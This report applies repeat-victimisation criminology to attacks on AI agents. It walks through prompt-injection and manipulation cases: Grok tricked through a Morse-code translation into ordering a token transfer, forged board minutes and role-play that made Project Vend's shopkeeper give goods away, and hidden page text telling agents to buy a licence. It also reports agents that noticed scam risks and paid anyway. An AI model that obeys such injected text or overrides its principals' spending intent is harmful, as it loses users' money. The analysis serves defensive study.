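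The models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo defended against 78% of the attacks, Claude Instant against 13% and PaLM 2 against 8%. Newer models, such as those in the Gray Swan tests, are far harder to attack successfully. An attacker who finds a text that works on a newer model has more reason to reuse it, but it may work on fewer accounts.

These differences make the percentages a poor guide to the risk a shopping agent faces in 2026. The game is better evidence of how people behave when attacks are easy to copy and their results are easy to see.

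### Testing repeat victimisation directly

Chen and colleagues measured what victims did after an attack. Researchers could use the same public data to check whether attackers returned, because Toyer and colleagues released attacker and target identifiers, timestamps, outcomes, texts and both players' balances before and after each attack.

A simple test would adapt Chen and colleagues' method by matching accounts instead of texts. Suppose Ann robs Bob's account. A researcher would look for other accounts that used the same model, had similar balances and were robbed at about the same time by someone else. If Ann attacks Bob again more often than she attacks those accounts, something about her own theft probably drew her back.

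This test is more informative than studies of burglary because it includes failed attempts. A rise in Ann's attempts on Bob would show that she was choosing him again. A rise in her success rate, with no change in his defence, would suggest that she had learned how to beat it. Police records combine these two effects because they mostly contain completed burglaries and attempts that someone noticed.

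The researcher could then fit the full repeat-risk formula. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, developed such a model for crime in Pittsburgh, in which the parameter θ is the same as n. An earlier model by Mohler, described in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), included both a background rate and follow-on crimes, and it predicted crime better than fixed hotspots or near repeats alone.

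For the game, it would help to split n into three parts:

n = n(same thief, same account) + n(other thieves, same account) + n(other accounts)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three parts were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. Then n would be 0.35, and 100 initial thefts would lead to about 154 in total. Most of the follow-on thefts would be from other accounts, so warning other players could prevent more of them than protecting the first victim. If the first part were the largest, protecting the victim would matter more. The second part could be above zero because strangers see the public feed of recent heists.

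The background rate would be the hardest part to get right, because lasting differences between accounts can look like a boost, as they did with the burgled shops. Reinhart and Greenhouse found this bias in simulated crimes, and *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) reports it in simulated data on many subjects. Each account would therefore need its own background rate, b(i), with a new value whenever the owner changed the defence. Chen and colleagues identified 53,974 defences that players put into use, so the data show when most of these changes happened.

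The researcher would also need to account for changes that affected every account. Toyer and colleagues found that attack techniques spread in waves. One technique told the model to play a sentient door with a new access code. A new technique could cause several thefts from one weak account in a day, even if no theft led to another. The background rate should therefore rise and fall with each technique's popularity, which the researcher could measure from attacks on other accounts.

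*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) warns that a model may misclassify the first few events in a record as background events because earlier events are missing from the data. The game's records of saved defences begin on 24 July 2023, five weeks after its attack records begin. A researcher could start the analysis on that date and use the earlier attacks only as history.

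The roughly 32,800 thefts average only seven per account. According to the same paper, estimating how the added risk fades without assuming the shape of the curve typically takes about 100,000 events per observation session. The researcher would have to assume a simple shape, such as exponential decay, and check whether other shapes gave similar values of n.

Because of the game's rules, the researcher should count a leaked code and the theft that followed as one crime, and exclude the time when an account was locked and could not be robbed. Some people may also have run several accounts. If Ann robbed Bob twice under different names, the data would show two thieves, so the estimate for returning thieves would be too low.

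## Thefts from crypto wallets run by AI agents

In March 2025 and again in May 2026, thieves stole from a crypto wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok only writes posts, and a separate trading agent called Bankr moves the money. People tag Bankr in a post and tell it in ordinary English what to buy, sell or send, and it carries out the order. Bankr uses software from the company Privy to create a wallet for every X account that deals with it. It then takes orders for that wallet from that account, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could spend Grok's money.

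### A token, a theft and a repair in one day

On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new crypto token. Grok chose DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created it. At the time, Bankr launched tokens only for accounts that held five million of Bankr's own tokens. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), someone from Bankr's community sent Grok's wallet the tokens it lacked. As DRB's official creator, Grok then earned a share of the token's trading fees.

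Later that day, a user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ETH of those fees, worth less than $10,000 (Peaster, 2025, *The Bankr $DRB Surge*). BlockTempo (2025) reproduces a post in which Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, explained that anyone can collect a token creator's fees on the creator's behalf, which sends the fees to the creator's wallet. According to Deployer, somebody collected Grok's fees this way, and a user then tricked Grok into sending them on. A thief may therefore be able to move fees into a wallet like this one before stealing them.

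X post IDs encode the time of posting, and those in Peaster's links show that Bankr launched DRB 76 seconds after Grok suggested the name. Grok posted the transfer about six and a half hours later. About three hours after that, Deployer announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

The repair was crude, but it seems to have worked. By 14 March the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees, dozens of times what the thief had taken. The press accounts mention no other theft for almost 14 months, even though the wallet held that much money and had just been robbed.

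### The second theft

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took three billion DRB tokens from the same wallet. The attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a tradable digital pass that unlocked more of Bankr's transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructed the next steps from posts on X, although the attacker had deleted the original prompt. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok replied with a translation that tagged Bankr and contained an instruction to send the tokens. Bankr treated this as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out.

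Decoding Morse code is a normal request for a chatbot, and Bankr is built to send tokens when asked. The theft was possible because Bankr treated anything Grok posted as Grok's own instruction, even when Grok was repeating a stranger's words.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, which summarises an analysis by the blockchain security company SlowMist, puts the loss at $174,570 and says that the attacker returned 80% to 88% of it. Some reports describe the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. BeInCrypto reports that a group called the DRB Task Force disputes this, saying that the attacker offered to return the money only after the token's community had obtained his personal details.

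Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankr had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, and that the rule was missing from a complete rewrite of the agent. Bankr has since added a stricter block. It also pointed owners to a setting that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

### Same wallet, same weakness

The theft of 4 May was a repeat, in which the attackers targeted the same wallet and again used Grok's words to make Bankr pay. The victim is harder to identify. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet, and Bankr says it holds no keys to it, although SlowMist's analysis calls it a custodial wallet, one whose keys a company holds for the user. The DRB community took part in deciding what to do about the missing 20%. But whoever had a claim to the money in 2025 presumably still had one in 2026.

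A flag, meaning a weakness that any offender could use, explains most of what happened. In this case, the weakness was that Bankr obeyed Grok. Bankr removed it in March 2025 but later brought it back by accident, so the baseline b(i) in the repeat-risk formula fell and then rose again.

The 423 days between the two thefts are therefore misleading, because thieves could not use this route while the block was in place. The relevant gap began when the rewritten agent went live, but the press accounts don't give that date. If the second theft came within days of the rewrite, someone was probably checking regularly whether Bankr would answer Grok. If it came many months later, someone may have rediscovered the weakness.

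There may also have been a boost. The first theft was public, so anyone who followed crypto news in 2025 could learn that Grok would pay a stranger who asked in the right way. The gift of the membership pass also resembles the earlier gift of five million tokens and might have been inspired by it. But both gifts exploited the same feature of Bankr, which granted powers to any wallet that held certain assets, even if a stranger had sent them. Two people could easily have noticed that independently. Nothing in the published accounts connects the 2025 thief with the 2026 thief.

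### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May 2026, 15 days after the second theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. In the post, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Bankr said it had temporarily locked down its system and would reimburse all losses, but it did not say how the attacker got in.

SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr again, according to AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026). That explanation is incomplete because, by Bankr's account, each wallet takes orders from its own X account. A post by Grok could empty Grok's wallet, but it should not be able to empty 14 wallets that belong to other people. The attacker would also have needed to deceive Bankr about who was giving the order,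 and to get past the stricter block on Grok that Bankr had just introduced.

Bankr's advice to the victims suggests a different route, the theft of wallet keys. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr told them to create new seed phrases on clean devices and scan their own devices for malware. A wallet derives its keys from its seed phrase, a list of words, so this advice makes sense if someone stole the keys, though it would do little about an agent that obeys the wrong person. However, companies often give such advice before they know what happened. Bankr's agent was also answering victims' questions, so some of the guidance may have been a language model's stock reply.

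The size of the loss is unclear too. AMBCrypto puts it at $150,000, while MetaTrader reports that three addresses Yu linked to the attacker held $440,000. Both figures could be right if the addresses also contained money from elsewhere. Alternatively, AMBCrypto's figure may come from the theft of 4 May, which many reports put at $150,000.

The 14 thefts count as near repeats of the theft from Grok because they hit the same kind of wallet on the same platform. News of the earlier theft may have drawn thieves to Bankr, or the timing may be a coincidence. If three attacks happened at random times in the 15 months from March 2025 to May 2026, there would be about an 18% chance that at least two fell within 15 days of each other. May 2026 was also a busy month for thieves, and BeInCrypto cites a count of 14 hacks of decentralised finance protocols in the month up to that point.

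It is also unknown whether the same person carried out both attacks in May. A researcher could check whether Yu's three addresses had ever exchanged money with the addresses that received Grok's tokens. A direct link would be good evidence of a single attacker, but finding none would mean little because anyone can create a new address for free.

### Losses that look like tricked agents

In March 2025, the month of the first theft from Grok, an agent called aixbt that posts about crypto on X lost about 55 ETH, or roughly $100,000. Its team said that nobody had tricked the agent, and that an intruder had got into the dashboard they used to control it and given it orders from there. From the outside, the theft looked much like the one from Grok, because in both cases an agent on X sent its money to a stranger.

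If that is right, even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have lost the money, because the orders came through the operator's own controls. Other agents on the same model would face no extra risk unless they shared the dashboard or its passwords. But the explanation comes from the team itself, and a company might rather admit to a stolen password than to an agent vulnerable to prompt injection.

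Lobstar Wilde, another agent with a crypto wallet, lost even more in February 2026, apparently without an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts that a stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth about $320, and it sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. The incident was reported as an error. Even if the stranger lied about the reason for asking, the lie would explain only the loss of the $320 requested, and the rest would still be a mistake.

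*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes checking an agent's payments against a registered cap or list of permitted recipients. The check would treat the second theft from Grok and Lobstar Wilde's error alike, because it tests only the payment, not how anyone persuaded the agent to make it. That seems reasonable for settling an insurance claim but not for predicting the next loss, since only Grok had a thief who might return. Lobstar Wilde's very public mistake could still attract thieves if it convinces them that the agent is easy to fool.

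The theft from aixbt and the first theft from Grok happened a few days apart, but they probably had nothing in common except that both agents were on X and had money. A researcher who recorded all these losses as prompt injections would count the aixbt theft as a near repeat of the Grok theft.

### What public ledgers record

Blockchains are public ledgers, so anyone can look up a payment's time, amount and destination, and the wallet's balance beforehand. Researchers could use these records to measure the time between thefts from one wallet, or between a refill and the next theft. They could also check whether money stolen from different wallets went to the same address.

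Ledgers can help show what the victims had in common. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, examined 2,442 wallets that a thief had drained of ETH and looked up when each had first received money. Nine in ten of those dates fell within the same 11 months, with six wallets first funded in June 2023 and 608 in July. If the owners had just clicked on bad links, the dates should have been scattered across Ethereum's history. Bitquery used the dates to trace the sign-ups to a single product, LootBot, and concluded that the thief had the wallets' keys.

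The same method could be useful for the 14 Bankr wallets, although the LootBot thefts did not involve a tricked agent. If all 14 wallets were created within the same few weeks, that would suggest leaked keys and make Yu's theory less likely. Because the sample is small and many users may have joined in that period anyway, the researcher would need to compare these wallets with other Bankr wallets.

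Counting thefts by address can be misleading. White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, describes a thief who stole from 16 wallets within a day. The wallets belonged to three allied AI-themed crypto companies, with no sign that an AI agent ran them. Counting by address gives 16 thefts, but there were only three victims, and the thief may have broken in just once. A Knox test on the wallets would find a tight cluster of thefts, even if the thief learned nothing from one theft that helped with the next.

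The larger problem is that a ledger records payments but not the reasons for them. The second theft from Grok appears as an ordinary transfer of three billion tokens. A payment the owner wanted would look the same, and so would Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The instruction that caused the theft was on X, and the attacker deleted it. The refund came in ETH and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, so a program looking only for returned DRB would miss it and overstate the loss.

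The ledger also has no record of orders that Bankr refused, so it doesn't show whether thieves kept trying to rob Grok's wallet while the block was in place. Researchers could answer such a question from the Tensor Trust data, but for a real agent they would need the operator's logs.

Incident lists add some of the missing detail, but they were not designed for studying repeat targeting. SlowMist's public log of 2,360 hacks usually gives the loss and the method but seldom identifies the attacker. None of 20 consecutive entries from autumn 2026 gives prompt injection as the method. The one victim with "AI" in its name, AlpsCon AI Trade Hub, lost about $153,000 through a publicly known test key and an accounting bug, so searching these entries for "AI" would have found a different kind of theft.

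The AI Incident Database also lists the theft of 4 May, as *Incident 1556* (2026). When a later incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the database files it as a "variant" under the first report instead of listing it separately. Counting the database's entries would therefore miss many repeats and near repeats.

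## Purchasing and customer service agents

Most of the evidence on purchasing and customer service agents comes from staged tests and a few real shops run by AI, where customers tried hard to trick the agents. This is because, unlike crypto wallet thefts, which anyone can look up, a payment to a fake shop or a fraudulent refund is usually recorded only by the company and its bank.

### Agents on scam websites

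*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with frauds designed for people, which rely on deception rather than prompt injection. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them on ordinary errands, such as booking a rental or buying a course. Each site showed a warning sign before the agent could pay, such as a deposit that would not count towards the rent. The researchers had to add this sign to about half of the sites, because many real scams show no sign of fraud until the goods fail to arrive.

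Six models each attempted 377 tasks once. The scam succeeded in 11% of tasks against GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, 23% against Kimi K3, 26% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so the models with lower scam rates were not avoiding scams simply by refusing to buy.

Agents went along with 28% of scams involving payments but only 2% of those asking for credentials, card details or wallet access. This difference affects repeat targeting because a thief who receives a payment has to get the agent to make another, while a stolen card number can be used again without the agent.

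That may not be difficult. In 45% of the 492 successful scams, the agent mentioned a specific risk and went ahead anyway. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. Agents usually justified going ahead by saying the user had asked for the task, and some treated the user's spending limit as approval for fees the user didn't know about.

Some sites were also far more convincing than others. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled none of the six models and 13 fooled all six. If every site had been equally convincing, about 80 would have fooled none, and probably not one would have fooled all six. Part of the difference comes from sites that asked for secrets, which rarely fooled any model. But the most convincing sites looked like ordinary shops asking for ordinary payments, and a scammer with such a design could use it on agents from every company, even if the agents have no software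 in common.

For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. The success rate of payment scams fell from 34% to 2%, and completion of legitimate tasks fell by three percentage points. An owner who added such a sentence after a first loss could make a second much less likely, though it would help less with scams that show no warning signs before payment.

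The test began with the agent already on the scam site, so it does not measure how often agents would end up there. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi in which Perplexity showed risky shops in 15% of its answers to shopping questions, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. More than half of the answers that showed a risky shop recommended it. An agent that asks the same question next month may find the same shop.

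### Which frauds are worth repeating

The table gives the average success rate for several types of scam in Wu and colleagues' test. The last column is an inference about the fraudster's incentives.

| Type of scam | Success rate | What the fraudster could gain by trying the same agent again |
|---|---|---|
| Investment with implausible returns | 34% | A larger deposit, especially if the site shows a fake profit |
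| Goods that never arrive | 31% | Another sale, if the shop changes its name |
| Hidden subscription | 26% | Little, because the charge already recurs |
| Fee to release a payout | 21% | Another fee, because the payout never comes |
| Top-up to unlock paid work | 20% | Another top-up |
| Fake login or card form | 7% | Little, because the thief can use the stolen details directly |

Scams that demand money in stages seem the most likely to target the same agent repeatedly. A site shows the agent a balance, asks for a fee to release it, then invents a tax. People often keep paying because they have already paid so much, but nobody has tested whether agents do too.

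Agents that had paid one fee would be more likely than average to pay another, even if the first payment did not change their behavior. Success rates for payout scams ranged from 8% to 38% across the six models, so the agents that paid the first fee would tend to be running on the more susceptible models. If the models were equally common and the second demand was as convincing as the first, 21% of all agents would pay the first fee and 25% of those would pay the second.

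### Genuine sellers who overcharge

Some of the most likely repeat offenders are real businesses. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated twenty classes of fraud against agents that pay for online services. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should, for example by charging above the quoted price or adding a made-up fee. Neither checking the seller's identity nor filtering for injected instructions would help in these cases.

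The detector flagged only one of 36 sessions in which a seller overcharged by 15% to 70%. It also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, so it was no better than chance. Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices vary too. In the simulated honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases were priced more than 15% above the quote, so an agent that refused them all would lose about one honest purchase in seven.

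Repeated overcharging is much easier to see in the history of purchases from one seller. Suppose a seller always charges at least 15% too much. One such purchase is unremarkable. But if honest overruns are independent, an honest seller would exceed that level on three purchases in a row about once in 320 times, and on five in a row about once in 15,000. Independence is a strong assumption, because a seller whose costs have risen may exceed an old quote every time. Knowing what the seller charges other buyers would therefore help. Srivastava and Paul consider this the only reference price that a patient seller cannot gradually shift.

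Transaction history also helps detect other kinds of fraud. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) added information about past spending, timing and dealings with merchants to a fraud detector for simulated agent payments. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 52% to 67%.

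Fraud can be hard to distinguish from an accidental error. Retry farming, one of the six frauds, leads an agent to pay twice for the same thing. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught all 28 retry farming sessions, but the same check also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice by accident. Payments to one seller "failing" far more often than payments to others would be a reason to suspect that seller.

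Investigating each payment would cost far more than the fraud. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detector on their test traffic would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. If a seller adds 30% to a median payment, the loss is about a fifth of a cent, so a $1 review pays for itself only if it prevents about 480 more overcharges of that size. People can therefore afford to investigate a seller or an agent only after many suspicious payments.

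The problem disappears for larger purchases. Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point at a median payment of about 5 cents, and a $1 review costs little compared with the $218 orders that agents typically place on Forter's network. The real payments behind the simulation came from only six agents, one of which made 82% of them. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, which released the detector.

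### Flaws in payment platforms and pages that ask for money

Agents that run on different models may pay through the same platform. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) found 33 weaknesses in CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, three systems that agents use to find services and pay for them. Some could let an attacker redirect a payment or use one authorisation twice. Changing the model would not remove the weaknesses, because they are in the code around it. In the repeat-risk formula, each weakness is a flag that every deployment on the platform shares.

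Separate teams also made the same mistakes in their code. All three systems exposed credentials where outsiders might read them, and two accepted information from a central registry without checking that it was genuine. A thief who had learned to exploit one platform would know what to try on the next. Breaches could therefore spread between companies that share no software, which would complicate the prediction that shared software matters most.

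Louck's findings concern possible attacks, not actual thefts. Louck found most of the 14 weaknesses in Google's protocol by analysing its sample code rather than attacking a running system, and Google's bug reward programme declined the reports. But a newer version of CoralOS had fixed only one of the 11 weaknesses that Louck found in that system.

Criminals are already writing web pages that try to make agents pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes fake software documentation with hidden text that told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler tested the page on 26 models in an agent with no spending limit, and four paid. The same attacker had ten similar sites, with bait that included restaurant bookings, visas and trainers.

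A page like this could rob an agent repeatedly without any further work by the attacker. An agent with no memory that hit the same error a week later might buy the licence again, and the owner might not notice a $3 charge. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes a Zscaler director who suspects that the attacker chose small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. With ten sites, the attacker also has several chances to catch the same agent.

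There is no sign yet that a real agent paid. Every payment the attacker's crypto wallet had received was larger than the amount requested on the page. The attacker also accepted card payments, which would not appear in the wallet, and used the page to seek money from human developers as well as agents.

### Shopkeepers that gave things away

In December 2023 a man persuaded a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a new SUV for $1. The dealership did not sell the car at that price. Screenshots spread quickly, and other people came to try their own tricks on the chatbot.

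Later experiments put AI agents in charge of real stock. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, reports that staff negotiated with the agent by chat and talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

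The agent could take notes, so a complete lack of storage doesn't explain the relapse. Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial challenges. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. That willingness would be a flag (a lasting trait that makes a target vulnerable) rather than a boost (an effect of one incident that makes the next more likely).

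For the next phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper a system for tracking customers and added a second agent as its manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December follow-up, reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added the manager. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them.

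Discounts alone may make the repair look more successful than it was. The published figures count concessions rather than their value, so the total loss may have fallen by much less than 80%. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to the repair, because staff had begun to tire of asking for deals and had moved on to other tricks.

The clearest case of a repeat attacker was at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic invited reporters to test the AI shopkeeper in November 2025. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then declared a free-for-all. A colleague got every price cut to zero by citing an invented company rule.

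After about a week, Anthropic installed a newer model and the manager agent, which at first refused such requests. Long returned with forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority, and everything was free again. Long beat the same shop twice within three weeks, but by different methods. This doesn't fit the prediction that a second attack will resemble the first, although the upgrade may have forced the change. Since Anthropic wanted the reporters to break the system, the case is weak evidence of how often thieves would return.

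Later agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another Andon Labs agent that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery claiming a request was official. That was only one letter, however, and Long's first success took hours.

### Thieves, and customers who ask again

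A customer who gets 10% off by asking will probably ask again. This isn't a crime, but the sales records would show one concession soon followed by another to the same person, which is also the pattern a boost effect would produce. A researcher who counted every unwise discount as a breach would overestimate how often one breach follows another.

One way to separate hostile customers from ordinary ones is to ask whether they lied. Long's use of forged minutes was hostile by this standard, while an employee who only asked for a lower price on a tungsten cube was an ordinary customer. Applying the test requires knowing what the customer told the agent, so counting discounts is not enough.

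Some cases are less clear. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create one and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. Each increase gave the customer a reason to ask for another. Persistence alone would not make this fraud, and the hour is best counted as one incident.

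There is little evidence of criminals repeatedly abusing refund agents in 2026, though one person can find weaknesses in many chatbots. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from a few weekends of testing customer service chatbots. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects organised groups to automate thousands of refund claims. It also warns that a shop with a reputation for easy refunds could attract more fraudsters. If this forecast is right, earlier fraud would boost the shop's risk of being targeted by new offenders.

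Some shops already look for repeated claims. The e-commerce writer Armando Roggio lists manual reviews of accounts with unusual refund histories among the measures merchants can take. Merchants could use such reviews to catch a thief who keeps using one account, but they would miss one who opens a new account for each claim. They might also trouble an honest customer who has received several faulty products.

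### Measuring a second encounter

These tests mostly measure first encounters. Wu and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, so their results show how easily agents fall for a scam, but not whether being scammed once changes the risk of being scammed again.

Simply sending deceived agents back to the same sites would give a misleading measure of repeat targeting, because some sites fool agents far more often than others. In Wu and colleagues' test, the hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the successful scams, which works out to a success rate of nearly three quarters on those sites and about 9% on the rest. Even if neither side had learned anything, an agent that returned to the site that had fooled it would therefore be fooled again about half the time, compared with 22% for all first visits.

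A better experiment would decide at random which agents had been victims. Researchers could give identical copies of an agent a stored record of an earlier purchase, from a scam shop for half the copies and from an honest shop for the rest. Each copy would then visit the same scam shop, a new shop running the same fraud, or a site with a different fraud. Because the copies differ only in their records, any difference in how often they pay that is too large to be chance would come from the earlier purchase. Some records should say that the goods never arrived and others should leave this out, since users may not tell their agents about it.

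With about 340 visits in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 28% to 38%. In practice they would need more visits, because visits to the same site tend to have similar results. They should also test copies with no stored record. These copies have nothing to learn from, so any repeat targeting of agents without a record in real use would have to come from attackers' choices or lasting weaknesses.

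A second experiment could measure those choices. Participants would earn a share of what they extracted from ten mock shops with identical refund agents. After a first success, a participant who chose the next shop at random would return to the same one 10% of the time. A much higher rate would indicate a boost, because the agents are all equally weak. Recording failed attempts would show whether participants also became better at fooling the agent. Another group, told to get the best price without lying, would show how often ordinary customers return just because asking worked.

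## Repair and logging after a breach

After a breach, an operator has to decide what to repair, when to let the agent spend again and what to record. No study seems to have compared ways of making these decisions for AI agents in real use. Criminologists have tested repairs on burgled homes, though, and some of what they learned should carry over.

### Repairs that reduced burglary

The best-known project took place on Kirkholt, a council estate of 2,280 homes in Rochdale, in north-west England, where burglars broke into about one home in four in 1986. *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale* (Forrester, Chatterton and Pease, 1988) describes how the project began with interviews of 76 burglars, the victims of 237 burglaries and 136 neighbours to find out how burglars chose homes and got in.

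The project based its repairs on the answers. In 22% of burglaries the burglar had forced the door with pressure, so a better lock on the same frame would have achieved little. Nearly a third of victims were worried about how long their homes had stayed insecure, so the project arranged for an extra joiner. From November 1986, police officers visited victims within days to look for weak points, and the council fixed them. The project also replaced coin-operated gas and electricity meters, because about half of the burglaries involved meter cash. It asked neighbours to keep watch as well.

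Burglaries on the estate fell from 316 in the first nine months of 1986 to 147 in the same months of 1987, while they rose slightly in the rest of the police sub-division. The number of homes burgled more than once within seven months fell from 41 to 8. Most of that drop would be expected from the overall decline, because when burglary becomes rarer, the number of homes burgled twice by chance falls even faster. Forrester and colleagues calculated that the overall decline alone would have cut repeats to 27% of their earlier level, which is about 11 homes. The project probably reduced burglary, but it is less clear that it had an additional effect on repeats.

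It is also impossible to tell which measure had the largest effect. Removing the meters may have mattered as much as the repairs. For an agent, the equivalent of removing the meters would be to keep less money in its wallet.

A later project in Huddersfield, a police division of 220,000 people, gave victims more help each time they were burgled. *Biting Back II* (Chenery, Holt and Pease, 1997) lists the measures, and this table shows some of them.

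| Response | Burglaries in a year, including the latest | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | One | Rapid repairs, security advice, loan of a temporary alarm |
| Silver | Two | Visit from a crime prevention officer, monitored alarm, police patrols twice a week |
| Gold | Three or more | Hidden cameras and alarms, daily police patrols |

The emphasis moved from prevention to catching the burglar as the number of burglaries rose. Domestic burglary fell by 30%, and silver and gold responses to it fell from 59 in January 1995 to 15 in March 1996. Chenery and colleagues accept that they cannot prove beyond doubt that the scheme caused the fall.

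The scheme worked less well for car crime, partly because the project counted a second crime as a repeat only if it involved the same household's vehicles in the same place. Someone whose car was broken into at home and then at work therefore got the bronze response twice. An operator that counts breaches by deployment would make the same mistake if it replaced a breached agent and the new one was breached too.

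*Preventing Repeat Victimization* (Grove, Farrell and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 31 evaluations of such projects, most of them about burglary. Crime fell relative to comparison groups by an average of a sixth across all the projects and up to a fifth in the burglary projects. Results varied widely, and Farrell and Pease count 17 of 24 projects in which burglary fell at all. The College of Policing's *Measures to reduce repeat victimisation* (2023) rates the evidence that the approach reduces burglary as very strong, but the evidence on how it works as low.

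### Why advice did little

Grove and colleagues found that physical security and neighbourhood watch worked better than advising or educating victims. Advice prevents a burglary only if the victim acts on it, and many victims cannot or will not pay for new locks. Some don't remember the advice. Nearly every burglary victim in Huddersfield received advice both in writing and from a police officer, but only 56% of survey respondents said they had received any.

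An operator who emails users to warn them about prompt injection will probably be disappointed for the same reasons. Advice to the agent is different because the agent reads its instructions every time. A one-sentence warning stopped most of the payment scams in Wu and colleagues' test. But the scam sites in that test stayed the same, and attackers like the one in Deep and colleagues' test keep revising their approach. A warning is an easy first repair for an agent, but it shouldn't be the only one.

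### Restarting a system that is still weak

The quickest response to a breach is to restart the agent with a clean memory, but a study of web servers shows the problem with doing only that. In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested software that monitors a web application for signs of an attack and replaces the infected copy with a fresh one. They attacked a deliberately vulnerable application in two ways, with ten runs of each and two attacks per run.

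Every attack succeeded, and each time the software detected it and wiped whatever the attacker had planted. Detection took three to four seconds on average, and the restart took nine to ten. But the new copy had the same vulnerability, so the next attack succeeded too. Gijsen and colleagues point out that this cycle would continue indefinitely unless someone fixed the vulnerability.

The defence also got worse under repeated attacks. After detecting one attack, the software ignored identical attack steps for 60 seconds, a rule meant to stop it from overreacting. After five restarts, the platform that ran the application began delaying further ones, because it normally treats frequent restarts as a sign of a faulty program. The researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand instead of using the AI attacker they had planned, so the experiment does not show how well a more inventive attacker would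 do.

Restarting an agent after a theft does not recover the stolen money. If an agent can pay out $100 per session and its operator restarts it after each theft, an attacker who succeeds once a minute will take $6,000 in an hour. A spending limit therefore needs to apply over a period of time and carry over when the agent restarts.

### Six steps after a breach

The operator should first stop payments by cancelling the card, withdrawing the agent's authority to sign transactions or sending refund requests to a person. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, since it has just followed someone else's instructions. If the attacker may have a crypto wallet's keys, the operator also has to move the money to a new wallet. Evidence from other settings supports acting quickly. Weisel reports that the risk of a repeat is highest immediately after the first crime, whatever the type of crime, and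 in Tensor Trust most attackers who obtained an access code used it within the hour.

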